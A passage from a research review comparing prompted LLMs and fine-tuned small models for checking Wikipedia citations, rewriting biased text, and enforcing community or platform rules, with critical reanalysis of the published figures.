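2. Fetch the source and strip out menus and other clutter.
3. Find the passages that bear on the claim.
4. Decide whether they support it fully, partly or not at all.

Checking a sentence against its source is difficult from the start because one sentence can make several assertions. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, the log of a Wikimedia Foundation feasibility study, gives the example of a sentence saying that the band Soundgarden signed to A&M Records in 1989, that A&M is a major label, and that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label. A source could confirm the signing and the year but not the rest. The first fifty claims in the study contained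 an average of 4.5 such assertions.

Many editors would accept a source that supports only part of a sentence and leave the remaining details to other references. A model that checks every part might mark the same source as supporting little of the sentence. How much evidence counts as enough therefore depends partly on community habit. One researcher checked 51 citations added by people with fewer than ten edits and found that about 30 percent fully supported the claim, 25 percent partly supported it and 25 percent did not support it. The rest were in other languages or unreachable. Because partial support was about as common as no support, the number of false alarms a judge raises depends heavily on how it treats partial support.

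The third step gets harder when the evidence is scattered. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2026) studied biographies and their cited sources in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* An earlier version of the paper (Walden and colleagues, 2025) reported that when a claim in the body of an article needed several sentences of evidence, those sentences were 8.7 sentences apart on average. Among the search methods whose results were broken down by the number of evidence sentences, the best lost more than ten points with each additional sentence it had to find.

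### Eight LLM judges and a council of six

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested whether checking that a source supports a claim requires an expensive model, in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* They generated a long report on 25 topics, from Amtrak to Antarctic penguins, containing 624 pairs of a claim and a cited web page. They then altered about 60 percent of the claims, for example by changing a date or reversing cause and effect.

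Eight LLMs judged whether each cited source was relevant to its claim and whether it supported the claim. One altered claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant but does not support the claim, since it defines the series as infinite.

The table gives F1 for recognising good citations. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC both measure agreement with the labels, corrected for chance. Costs are multiples of the cheapest model's cost, converted from the published logarithms.

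| Model | Relative cost | Relevance, F1 | Relevance, kappa | Support, F1 | Support, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
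| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 | 0.701 |

The F1 scores for relevance make the models look better than they are. Of the sources, 79.3 percent were labeled relevant, so a judge that always answered "relevant" would have an F1 score of 0.885, higher than six of the eight models. Its kappa would be 0, so kappa is the better measure here. For support, only 18.4 percent of pairs were labeled as supported, so a judge that always answered "supported" would have an F1 score of 0.31.

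Opus 4.6 has the best support score, but the confidence intervals of all eight models overlap. Leung and colleagues conclude that a judge need not be the most expensive model available. That seems right, although overlapping intervals don't show that the models are equally good. All eight judged the same pairs, so a paired comparison might have detected differences that can't be seen from the separate intervals.

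A bigger complication is that the labels came partly from LLMs. Six LLMs judged every pair, then a human reviewer went through their decisions and settled the 378 (out of 1,248) on which they had disagreed. The reviewer could also correct a mistake that all six had made, but only if they noticed it. The scores therefore measure agreement with an LLM consensus that one person edited. There was no second reviewer, so there is no human score to compare them with.

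Two of the tested models were also members of the council: GPT-5-mini, which came first on relevance, and Opus 4.6, which came first on support. The council was unanimous on 509 of the 624 support decisions. On those, each member's original verdict matched the label unless the reviewer overruled all six. Leung and colleagues think this overlap doesn't explain their findings, and they point to the disputed cases, where a person chose the label. In those cases, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance. On support, Opus 4.6 fell to 0.672, while GPT-5.4-mini, which was not on the council, rose to 0.780. The disputed cases therefore still favor cheaper models, but they don't confirm Opus 4.6's lead on support.

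Models with similar F1 scores also made very different mistakes. GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47 percent of the citations that did support their claims, and GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18 percent. Their F1 scores imply that they accepted about 2 percent and 14 percent of the unsupported ones, respectively. On Wikipedia, where most citations are presumably sound, GPT-OSS-120B would give editors a large number of false alarms. Its false alarm rate could be lower there than on the benchmark, which is a single document full of planted errors.

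### What two law-trained annotators found

*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts answers to legal questions. An LLM then splits each answer into claims, checks each claim against its cited passage, and labels it supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited (the citation is to the wrong rule). In the study, people also labeled claims without seeing the LLM's verdicts.

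Two law-trained annotators labelled 148 of these claims, 37 for each of the tool's four verdicts. They agreed on 131, or 88.5 percent, so people can apply the four labels fairly consistently. On those 131 claims, the tool's verdict matched the annotators' label only 45.8 percent of the time.

It did better when Qian and colleagues merged the three unfavourable labels into a single flag. Precision was 0.80, recall 0.88 and F1 0.84. Only one set of counts fits the published figures:

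| Tool's verdict | Annotators: needs attention | Annotators: supported |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 77 | 19 |
| Supported | 11 | 24 |

Nearly a third of the claims that the tool labeled as supported needed attention, and flagging all 131 claims would have scored an F1 of 0.80. These results are less encouraging than Qian and colleagues' description of the tool as a reliable flag with an advisory label.

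The recall figure also depends on the sampling. The sample had equal numbers of each verdict, so three quarters of its claims were flagged. If the tool flagged 20 of every 100 claims in ordinary use and was wrong at the same rates, about 16 of the flags would be right. About 25 of the 80 unflagged claims would also need attention, so recall would be around 40 percent. The annotators were the researchers' collaborators. They labelled the claims as the tool had split them, so the test couldn't detect any claims the tool had dropped.

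### Small models on the same task

Neither of those studies included a small fine-tuned model. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) introduced the best-known one for this task, also called MiniCheck, as a cheaper way to check text against a source document. One version has about 770 million parameters, slightly more than the small masked models in earlier sections. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that MiniCheck scored a macro F1 of 0.827 on roughly 3,000 claims from biographies, compared with 0.840 for GPT-4o.

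WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims paired with their cited sources, is closer to an editor's task. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), the specialised model MiniCheck scored 88.9 on it, level with OpenAI's o3-mini and ahead of GPT-4o at 83.1. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which was not trained for the task, scored 53.9 when prompted without examples.

Newer specialised models are larger. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) compared systems on a public leaderboard that includes WiCE. In November, the highest-ranked systems on the leaderboard were "decision models", which return a probability for a closed question instead of writing text. On WiCE, two decision models with 27 billion parameters each had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones) of 87.1 percent, and one with 9 billion had 85.1 percent. With only 358 claims, a two-point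 difference could easily be due to chance.

Across the leaderboard's eleven datasets, the two decision models that Hobbs and Hinson ran themselves accepted about 89 percent of supported claims but caught only about 67 percent of unsupported ones. A general-purpose frontier LLM was stricter and had a balanced accuracy of 79.6 percent on a sample of the claims, compared with 77.9 and 77.3 percent for the decision models on the full set. Hobbs and Hinson wrote one prompt for each model, so other prompts might change the ranking. Their company is developing a checker that combines all three models.

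*Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the most direct comparisons between LLMs and BERT-type models. Three experts labelled 1,444 citations as accurate, a minor error or a major error. The study fine-tuned nine small masked models on 1,154 of these and prompted nine LLMs without examples. In their best automated set-ups, both groups averaged a macro F1 of 0.56. The LLMs ranged from 0.36 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) to 0.69 (GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano), and the small models from 0.52 to 0.60. Five of the nine LLMs beat the best small model, but the test had only 144 citations.

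Better evidence helped both the small models and the LLMs. He et al. had GPT-5-mini trim each claim to the part that the citation covers and then use the trimmed version to search the cited paper. This raised the share of relevant sentences found from 50 to 64 percent. Compared with the best set-ups that used untrimmed claims throughout, average F1 rose by 0.12 for the small models and about 0.10 for the LLMs. On average, the models did as well with the evidence from the trimmed search as with evidence picked by people. The small models' scores therefore depended partly on the LLM that trimmed the claims.

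### SIDE and the editors' scripts

*Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) describes SIDE, a system that Meta researchers built to check Wikipedia citations. SIDE gives each citation a support score and searches the web for a better source when the score is low. The scorer is a small model, a fine-tuned BERT, that scores each passage of the source separately and uses the highest score as the citation's score. The researchers trained it to rank the source that editors had chosen above other pages on the topic, so its training data included no citations labelled as bad.

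The test set mixed 730 citations that editors had tagged "failed verification" with 738 from featured articles. At a threshold that caught 15 percent of the tagged citations, about 90 percent of the flags were correct, or roughly 110 correct flags and 12 false ones. Part of the test was easy, though, because tagged citations often link to general pages such as a newspaper's home page, and counting the levels in the web address was already a good predictor.

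A checker can miss evidence in a cited source. In a follow-up, Petroni and colleagues looked more closely at 136 citations for which crowdworkers had found no support after seeing one passage from each source. About 30 percent of the sources fully supported the claim, often across several passages. Another 7 percent had the evidence in a format the system couldn't read, such as video.

In a test of SIDE, Wikipedia editors looked at claims with low-scoring citations and said which source they would use. In 106 judgments, they chose SIDE's suggestion 26 percent of the time and the existing source 16 percent. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model aims to improve Wikipedia* reported that Meta released SIDE as open source without a partnership with Wikimedia.

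Editors have since written their own tools around LLMs. *Source Verification AI Assistant*, a 2023 script by Phlsph7, tries to quote the sentences in a source that support a claim. Its successor, *AI Source Verification* by Alaexis, returns one of three verdicts with an explanation. In Alaexis's tests, it caught about 70 percent of citations that didn't support the claim and wrongly flagged fewer than 15 percent of those that did.

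Alaexis finds a problem in one of every 20 to 50 references and warns that most flags will be false positives. If one in 50 references were bad and a judge wrongly flagged 15 percent of the good ones, checking 1,000 references would produce 14 correct flags and 147 false ones. Walden and colleagues report that about 30 percent of claims in the body of biographies lack support in their accessible sources. They had GPT-4o-mini judge each small part of a sentence separately, so a missing detail counts as a failure even if another reference covers it. The two figures measure different things, and a judge built to the stricter standard would raise far more flags.

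The Foundation's researcher tried both kinds of model but published only impressions of the smaller one, the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck, which "did not seem effective". OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B did reasonably well on 37 hand-labelled claims, but it did not rate five claims as fully supported that the researcher had marked as supported. In two of these, the source text was missing its publication date, which better text extraction could recover. In two others, the model also required evidence for a minor detail, such as Sabrina Carpenter being American.

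### Sources that a judge cannot read or should not trust

The largest loss of citations in the Foundation's study came before any model gave a verdict. In a sample of edits from December 2025, 279 had added a citation. Of these citations, 20 had no web address, mostly because they cited books, and 8 had no clear claim. Another 59 addresses returned an error or nothing. That left 192, and roughly another tenth had a paywall or other obstacle. The researcher summarizes the loss as almost half of all citations, but these counts suggest closer to 40 percent.

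An unreadable source may still support the claim, so a checker needs a separate verdict for "could not check". Leung and colleagues instructed their judge to fail any claim it couldn't verify. If a site returned a login form instead of the article, a judge following that instruction would reject even a good citation. Their separate link test wouldn't catch this, because it only checks that the server returns a success code.

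Links also stop working. *Finding News Citations for Wikipedia* (2017) reported that around 26 percent of news citations in English Wikipedia had dead or redirected links. Archived copies can replace some of these, although some sites now block archives too.

AI-written text may cite works that do not exist. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes a system that looks up each reference in scholarly databases and has an LLM compare the details. The system was right on 88.9 percent of its test citations, which included invented references and real ones with altered details. Even a real source may not support the sentence that cites it. A review quoted in the Phabricator task covered 178 articles that a detector had flagged as AI-written. More than two-thirds of them had a plausible sentence citing a real, relevant-looking source that did not contain the information.

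A source can fully support a claim and still be unreliable. A self-published blog may state the claim word for word but fall short of Wikipedia's policy, and a model that only compares the two texts would accept it. None of the tests in this section scored judgments of reliability. The checker that Hobbs and Hinson describe normally weighs sources by quality, but they switched that feature off because the benchmark supplies the source.

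## Having a large model rewrite biased text

GPT-4 correctly distinguished biased sentences from neutral ones only about 60 percent of the time. But even when it wrongly flagged a sentence, it often identified the word most likely to bother an editor. It might therefore be useful for rewriting biased sentences if a person finds them first. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 to write neutral versions of 200 passages that Wikipedia editors had already revised for neutrality.

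### GPT-4's changes and the editors'

The prompt contained the four wording rules from the detection experiment. In half the runs, GPT-4 rewrote the passage directly. In the other half, it used a method called Constitutional AI, in which it first wrote a critique of how the passage broke the rules and then revised the passage to address the critique. The researchers ran each method with and without an extra instruction to change as few words as possible, which produced 800 rewrites. They compared each rewrite with the editor's revision of the same passage.

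GPT-4 changed an average of 13.9 words per passage, while the editors changed 3.8. (These counts leave out stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "they".) GPT-4 removed 79 percent of the words that the editors removed, but the editors removed only 37 percent of the words that GPT-4 removed. The word counts for the four methods in the table are calculated from the paper's regression results.

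| Method | Recall | Precision | Words removed | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique first | 89% | 29% | 8.4 | 17.5 |
| Critique first, few changes | 82% | 36% | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Direct | 77% | 37% | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Direct, few changes | 67% | 47% | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Wikipedia editors | – | – | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that editors neutralize text mainly by deleting words and GPT-4 mainly by adding them. This is true of the overall averages, but the critique step accounts for nearly all of the difference. When GPT-4 rewrote a passage directly, it removed slightly more words than it added, as the editors did. With the extra instruction, it changed only about six words per passage, but it left in a third of the words the editors removed.

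A model that deletes many words will remove some of the same words as the editor by chance. The editors' versions averaged 27.5 words. If about half of those were stopwords, deleting 5.8 of the other 14 at random would remove about 40 percent of the words an editor removed, with a precision of about 17 percent. GPT-4 did much better than that, so it seems able to find the offending words.

### Precision and recall for one sentence

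One passage, about a language that residents of Java rarely use, begins with "Unfortunately" and ends with "especially because they think out of date". The editor replaced "Unfortunately" with "Nowadays" and left the rest alone, including the broken grammar.

Both of GPT-4's versions dropped "Unfortunately" too. The direct version also changed the ending to "possibly because it is perceived as out of date". The version with a critique changed "rarely" to "less commonly" and replaced the ending with "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences".

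Let $A$ be the set of words that the model removed and $B$ the set that the editor removed, without stopwords. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}$$

Here $B$ contains only "unfortunately".

| Version | Words removed ($A$) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | unfortunately, especially, think | 1/3 = 33% | 1/1 = 100% |
| Critique first | unfortunately, rarely, especially, think, date | 1/5 = 20% | 1/1 = 100% |

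The measure treats all extra removals alike. Removing "think" fixed the grammar, but replacing "especially" with "possibly" made the explanation less certain, and the version with a critique lost the explanation altogether. The measure also ignores additions, so the 17.5 words that GPT-4 added per passage in its most expansive setting did not lower its precision.

### What readers preferred

Ashkinaze and colleagues then asked 147 Americans on Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies, to compare the rewrites. Each participant saw ten passages, each with the editor's version and one of GPT-4's, without knowing which was which. The prompts for GPT-4's versions all included the extra instruction to change little. Participants chose GPT-4's direct version as more neutral than the editor's 70 percent of the time, and its version with a critique 69 percent of the time. They chose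 the direct version as more fluent 65 percent of the time, and the version with a critique 57 percent of the time.

The preference doesn't seem to come from careless answers. Participants who got all three practice questions right chose GPT-4's version even more often, 75 percent of the time. Forcing people to choose doesn't explain it either. In a follow-up with 20 people who could also answer that there was no substantial difference, 56 percent of answers favoured the direct version, 15 percent the editor's and 28 percent neither. But the main study's margin of error, about three points, treats every choice as independent. Because the study used only 44 passages, that margin understates how much the result might change with other passages.

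These results are compatible with poor detection because the tasks differ. In the detection test, GPT-4 lost points for flagging editors' revised versions as biased. In the rewriting test, an editor had already found every passage biased, so GPT-4 could not make this kind of false alarm. It only had to find and replace the biased wording, and it could change several doubtful words to be safe. Readers may also have preferred its versions because some of the editors' versions were still biased.

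Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that tidier grammar and style also influenced the readers. That probably explains part of the preference, but it can't easily explain all of it. The direct version led by much more in fluency than the version with a critique did, but the two led by almost the same amount in neutrality.

*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) found a similar preference for heavy editing in online arguments. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to make arguments less hostile and easier to follow. Three native English speakers then ranked revisions by the original Llama, an older system, and the trained model after one round of editing and after eleven. They ranked the eleven-round version first 82 percent of the time, although by then its measured similarity to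 the original argument had fallen by about a third. People who choose the version that reads best may not notice or mind that its meaning has changed.

### Better and worse than the editor

In some cases GPT-4 arguably followed the neutrality policy more closely than the editor did. In the sentence about the herbal medicine clinic, the editor changed "can treat" to "treats", while GPT-4 wrote "provides services for" in one version and "claims to treat" in the other. The first avoids the question of whether the treatments work. The second is more debatable, because "claims" casts doubt on the clinic, and the prompt included a rule against wording that hints at how believable a statement is. Both are still better than the editor's version, but a measure that takes the editor's version as correct gives GPT-4 no credit for them.

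Other rewrites introduced new problems. A caption called Mathew Brady, who photographed the piano maker Henry Steinway, a "noted" photographer. The editor and GPT-4's direct version both removed the word. The version with a critique also removed it, but added similar, longer praise by describing Brady as "widely recognized for his contributions to photography".

Two of the researchers also checked 48 of GPT-4's rewrites by hand. They found unnecessary additions in 14 and unnecessary removals in three, but no invented facts. With a sample of that size, the true rate of invention could still be as high as about 6 percent. The additions were mostly hedges. One rewrite about a software feature added advice to check the documentation for the reader's operating system. Another added that scientists widely accept evolution. This is true, but an editor would have to decide whether it needs a source.

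LLMs can also change a text's meaning when the task is unrelated to neutrality. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that LLMs significantly altered the meaning of essays even when told to make only grammar edits.

Such changes are one reason to be wary of the readers' verdict, since Wikipedia's editors would have to check the rewrites. In interviews for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), editors complained that LLM text often breaks the neutrality policy by sounding too positive or promotional. They were talking about LLM writing in general, though, and nobody has yet repeated the blind comparison with editors as the readers.

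In March 2026, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline that prohibits using LLMs to generate or rewrite article content, according to Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Adair (2026) reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that editors may still accept an LLM's suggested copyedits to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the LLM adds no content. This exception does not cover having an LLM fix someone else's biased sentence.

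### Smaller changes

Examples may help to keep a model's changes close to an editor's. When Quaremba and colleagues had GPT-4o mini neutralize Wikipedia text, they compared a minimal prompt with one that explained the policy and included five examples. They measured the results with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 1 how much a rewrite and the editor's version overlap in short runs of words. In English, the fuller prompt raised BLEU from 0.34 to 0.55. A fine-tuned classifier rated about 90 percent of the rewrites neutral with either prompt, so the fuller prompt mostly helped the model avoid unneeded changes.

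Ziegenbein and colleagues tried to train the model itself to make restrained edits. They noticed that LLMs tend to scatter interdependent changes across a sentence, whereas people make self-contained edits that an author can accept or reject one at a time. With self-contained edits to the sentence about Java, an editor could accept the removal of "Unfortunately" and reject "possibly".

Training rewarded the 8-billion-parameter model for edits that kept the meaning, read fluently and followed the patterns of human revisions. The share of edits that passed all three tests rose from 54 to 67 percent, compared with 62 percent for GPT-5 with the same prompt. The trained model had an advantage because the programs that scored the final edits had also supplied its rewards. Human raters saw little difference after training, scoring its edits 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, up from 4.42.

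Small models can also learn to rewrite, though a BERT-type model needs a second component that generates text. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that the system Pryzant and colleagues trained on the Neutrality Corpus exactly reproduced the editor's version in 46 percent of single-word edits. *AutoJourn* (2026) reports a BLEU of 0.93 for BART, a small text-generating relative of BERT, after fine-tuning on the same corpus. BART isn't necessarily a better neutralizer than GPT-4o mini, because the two were tested on different data. Also, when the editor changed only a word or two, even an unchanged sentence gets a high BLEU, because it overlaps almost completely with the editor's version.

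### Giving the model only the rules that apply

The four wording rules fit into a short prompt, but the full neutrality policy runs to about 15,000 words. A developer could include all of it or have a program select the relevant parts. *Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) argues that the usual selection method picks the wrong parts.

The usual way is to cut the policy into short passages and have a model convert each passage, and the sentence to be repaired, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts on similar subjects get similar embeddings. The program then picks the passages $c$ with the highest cosine similarity to the sentence $x$:

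$$\operatorname{sim}(x, c) = \frac{\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{c}}{\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{c} \rVert}$$

Retrieving the closest passage works well for finding facts, because a passage that answers a question is usually about the same subject. But a rule often isn't about the same subject as the sentence that breaks it. Sun and colleagues give the example of a sentence that calls Hamas a "militant organization". The closest passage in the policy is about describing political movements. The rule that applies is about stating disputed descriptions in Wikipedia's own voice, and it shares hardly any words with the sentence.

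Their alternative has three steps:

1. An LLM turns the policy into 119 rules, each with a condition that can be checked and an action to take. For example, if a sentence makes an evaluative statement in the author's voice without attribution, the action is to use a neutral term or to attribute the statement to a source already named in the sentence.
2. For each rule separately, an LLM answers whether the sentence meets the condition. It doesn't see the action, which might tempt it to choose a rule just because the repair sounds useful.
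3. An LLM rewrites the sentence using only the actions of the rules that apply, without adding facts or sources.

They tested this on 107 sentences that editors had brought between 2020 and 2024 to Wikipedia's neutrality noticeboard, a page for discussing such disputes. An LLM given another prompt compared each rewrite with the editor's complaint and decided whether it fully resolved the problem. The table gives the percentage of sentences fixed by DeepSeek-V4 and the smaller Qwen3-30B.

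| Guidance in the prompt | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| Most similar passages, best of four settings | 60.8% | 58.9% |
| All rules | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Only the rules that apply | 68.2% | 64.5% |

The jump from 32.7 to 63.5 percent probably exaggerates the value of the policy. The published rewriting prompts include an instruction to return the sentence unchanged if none of the supplied guidance applies. If the runs without guidance used the same instruction, it would have favored leaving sentences unchanged. Qwen3-30B's near-perfect scores for fluency and for preserving content in those runs suggest that it left most sentences alone. GPT-4's rewrites also show that a model given four short rules can find many loaded words.

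Selecting rules gained DeepSeek-V4 another 4.7 points over using all of them, or five sentences out of 107. Even if the selected rules fixed those five and lost none that the full list had fixed, a difference that large would arise by chance with a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^5 \approx 0.06$. The result is therefore too weak to show that selection beats the full list, although it does shorten the prompt, to an average of 21 rules. The saving has a price, since step 2 asks 119 separate questions about every sentence. (The results list 131 rules for the runs that used all of them, without explaining the difference.)

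The evidence against choosing by similarity is stronger. With Qwen3-30B, Sun and colleagues used the same 119 rules and changed only how the program chose among them. Choosing by similarity fixed 54.2 percent of the sentences, and asking whether each rule applied fixed 64.5 percent. On a programming task, where the style rules mention the same features that appear in the code, similarity did almost as well as asking. This fits their explanation that similarity fails when the rules are abstract and the text is concrete.

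These sentences are probably easier to repair than most neutrality disputes, because Sun and colleagues kept only cases with a specific complaint about a single sentence. Their selection criteria didn't require other editors to agree with the complaint. DeepSeek-V4's rewrites also lost some content. On a five-point scale for preserving the original facts, they scored 4.13 with the selected rules and 4.24 with all of them, compared with 4.70 with no guidance.

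The fix rates depend on an LLM's judgment of neutrality, which *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* warns researchers not to take for granted. As a check, two university students rated rewrites of the first 40 sentences without knowing which method produced each one.

| Guidance in the prompt | Fixed, according to the LLM | Fixed, according to the students |
|---|---|---|
| 20 most similar passages | 47.5% | 65.0% |
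| All rules | 55.0% | 85.0% |
| Only the rules that apply | 70.0% | 92.4% |

The students and the LLM ranked the methods in the same order. In the students' ratings, the selected rules did significantly better than the similar passages but not significantly better than the full list. The students were also more lenient than the LLM, by 17 to 30 points. They weren't Wikipedia editors, so their ratings can't settle whether the model repairs about two thirds of biased sentences or nearly all.

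## Comparisons on the rules of other platforms

On Wikipedia, fine-tuned models usually predicted editors' past decisions better than prompted LLMs did. This result may be specific to Wikipedia, where much depends on editors' habits. Tests on other platforms cover a wider range of rules, from the customs of a single Reddit community to one-sentence instructions for software.

### Removed comments on Reddit

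Reddit consists of communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators who remove comments that break them. In an early test reported in *LLM-Mod* (2024), an LLM given the subreddit's rules caught only 43 percent of violations but passed 92 percent of acceptable posts.

In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared prompted LLMs with fine-tuned models on 150,000 comments from 15 popular subreddits. Moderators had removed half of the 10,000 comments from each subreddit. For each subreddit, the researchers fine-tuned three text-generating models on 8,000 comments and tested them on the other 2,000. These models have 8 to 12 billion parameters, far more than a small masked model. Every model, prompted or fine-tuned, received the comment, the one before it and a set of subreddit rules.

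The table gives averages over the 15 subreddits. The last column follows from the published accuracy and recall.

| Model | Accuracy | Removed comments flagged (recall) | Other comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo, fine-tuned | 77.9% | 77.7% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 77.2% | 77.5% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 72.5% | 71.5% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.8% | 44.7% | 13% |

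Zhan and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the fine-tuned models have better recall and the LLMs better precision. The LLMs' lead in precision is mainly due to Cohere's Command R+, whose flags were right 85.5 percent of the time. GPT-4o's precision was 76 percent, slightly below the roughly 78 percent of the fine-tuned Mistral NeMo. Command R+'s accuracy was no higher than GPT-4o's, so it can have caught at most about 38 percent of the removed comments.

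The researchers suggest using LLMs to remove comments automatically and fine-tuned models to pick out comments for moderators to review. Automatic removal looks safer on this balanced test set than it would be in practice. The researchers cite an estimate that about 5 percent of comments in popular subreddits are antisocial. At that rate, only about 24 percent of Command R+'s flags would be correct, so it would delete about three acceptable comments for each bad one.

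Training on one subreddit teaches a model how that subreddit's moderators apply the rules. In r/changemyview, users award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind, and moderators remove comments that misuse it. The fine-tuned models flagged some jokes about deltas that the moderators had left up. The training data contained nearly identical comments that moderators had removed, so Zhan and colleagues concluded that the models were right. The fine-tuned models averaged 91 percent accuracy in this subreddit, compared with 76 percent for GPT-4o with four examples in its prompt. However, they made some mistakes that the LLMs avoided, such as flagging the harmless comment "Very succinctly stated".

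Much of this knowledge doesn't carry over to other communities. On r/movies, models trained on other subreddits averaged 69 percent, well below the prompted LLMs' 77 percent. On r/askscience they averaged 58 percent, against 53 for the LLMs. Zhan and colleagues emphasise that the best model trained on another subreddit at least matched the best LLM on all three subreddits they examined closely, but they picked it from about 40 candidates using the test results, which a new community wouldn't have. They also tested whether models transferred better between subreddits with similar descriptions or similar rules. Each kind of similarity was significantly correlated with better transfer in two of 45 tests, about what chance would produce. The transferred models might have done better if their prompts had contained the rules of the subreddit they were judging, rather than those of the subreddit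 they were trained on.

The size of the fine-tuned models' advantage on the subreddits they were trained on is also uncertain. The comments date from 2016 and early 2017, but the researchers fetched the rules from Reddit later, for their own study. If a subreddit had changed its rules by then, the LLMs were given rules that its moderators hadn't applied, while the fine-tuned models could still learn the old rules from the training examples.

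### Slanted news, fake news and harmful tweets

In *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning with prompting on ten datasets in five languages. They fine-tuned small masked models, and tested the same text-generating models of 7 to 12 billion parameters both with fine-tuning and with prompting alone. The study didn't include the largest LLMs, so it can't show how they would do.

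The table gives weighted F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size. Hyperpartisan articles cover real events with a strong partisan slant. The models classified political leaning as left, centre or right.

| Task (English) | Text-generating model, prompted | Same model, fine-tuned | Best small masked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan articles | 0.810 (Llama) | 0.820 | 0.865 |
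| Political leaning | 0.465 (Llama) | 0.802 | 0.678 |
| Fake news | 0.623 (Mistral NeMo) | 0.855 | 0.893 |

Fine-tuning hardly improved Llama's judgements of hyperpartisan articles, probably because the slant shows in the wording and a prompt can describe what to look for. It greatly improved the model's judgements of political leaning, which is harder to recognise from a description.

The harmful-tweet results are less informative than they seem. In the Bulgarian test set, only 3 percent of tweets were harmful, so a judge that called every tweet harmless would have a weighted F1 of about 0.95, roughly the same as the fine-tuned Mistral NeMo's 0.946. In English, where 16 percent were harmful, the same judge would get about 0.77, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa did clearly better, with 0.923.

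Maggini and colleagues also compared ways of writing the prompt. With a political scientist, they wrote a codebook for each task that defined the category, listed features to look for and gave examples. The codebook often beat a prompt that guided the model through step-by-step reasoning. It was the best prompt on three of the ten datasets, including the hyperpartisan articles, while step-by-step reasoning significantly improved results only on the English fake news. But the codebook generally lowered scores for political leaning.

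Some of the advantage of fine-tuning in this study may come from the format of the answers. On a Spanish fake-news dataset, half true and half false, Mistral NeMo with step-by-step reasoning was right 16.8 percent of the time, while random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. The researchers counted as wrong any answer that their program couldn't interpret, which may explain why the score was so low.

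### Claims in familiar and unfamiliar text

A fine-tuned model can lose its whole advantage when it is tested on a different kind of text. *Less can be More* (Bell, 2025) tested how well models decide whether a sentence makes a checkable factual claim. Bell fine-tuned BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on about 10,400 sentences from political speeches, debates and fact-checks, then tested them on 2,600 more from the same sources and on 911 tweets. For comparison, he prompted GPT-3.5 with a definition and five examples.

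| Judge | Accuracy, familiar text | Accuracy, tweets |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 91.7% | 63.3% |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 91.1% | 63.7% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 82.4% | 68.0% |
| Always answering "claim" | about 48% | 63.0% |

BERT flagged nearly every tweet, including all but about four of the 337 that contained no claim. GPT-3.5 did better but still wrongly flagged 77 percent of those 337.

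The training data may have encouraged this failure. Nearly half of the sentences labelled as claims came from a fact-checking collection that contained only claims. BERT could label these correctly by recognising how fact-checkers phrase a claim, without learning what makes a sentence checkable. In that case, the 91.7 percent would also overstate its skill on familiar text.

### Explicit rules for web agents

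Prompted LLMs do much better when a rule spells out what counts as a violation. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on web agents, which are LLMs that operate websites by clicking and typing. Its benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, contains about 60,000 pairs of a rule and a log of an agent's actions. The researchers wanted each rule to state a single constraint that a judge could check against the log. For example, one rule forbids clicking "Delete" without a prior confirmation step.

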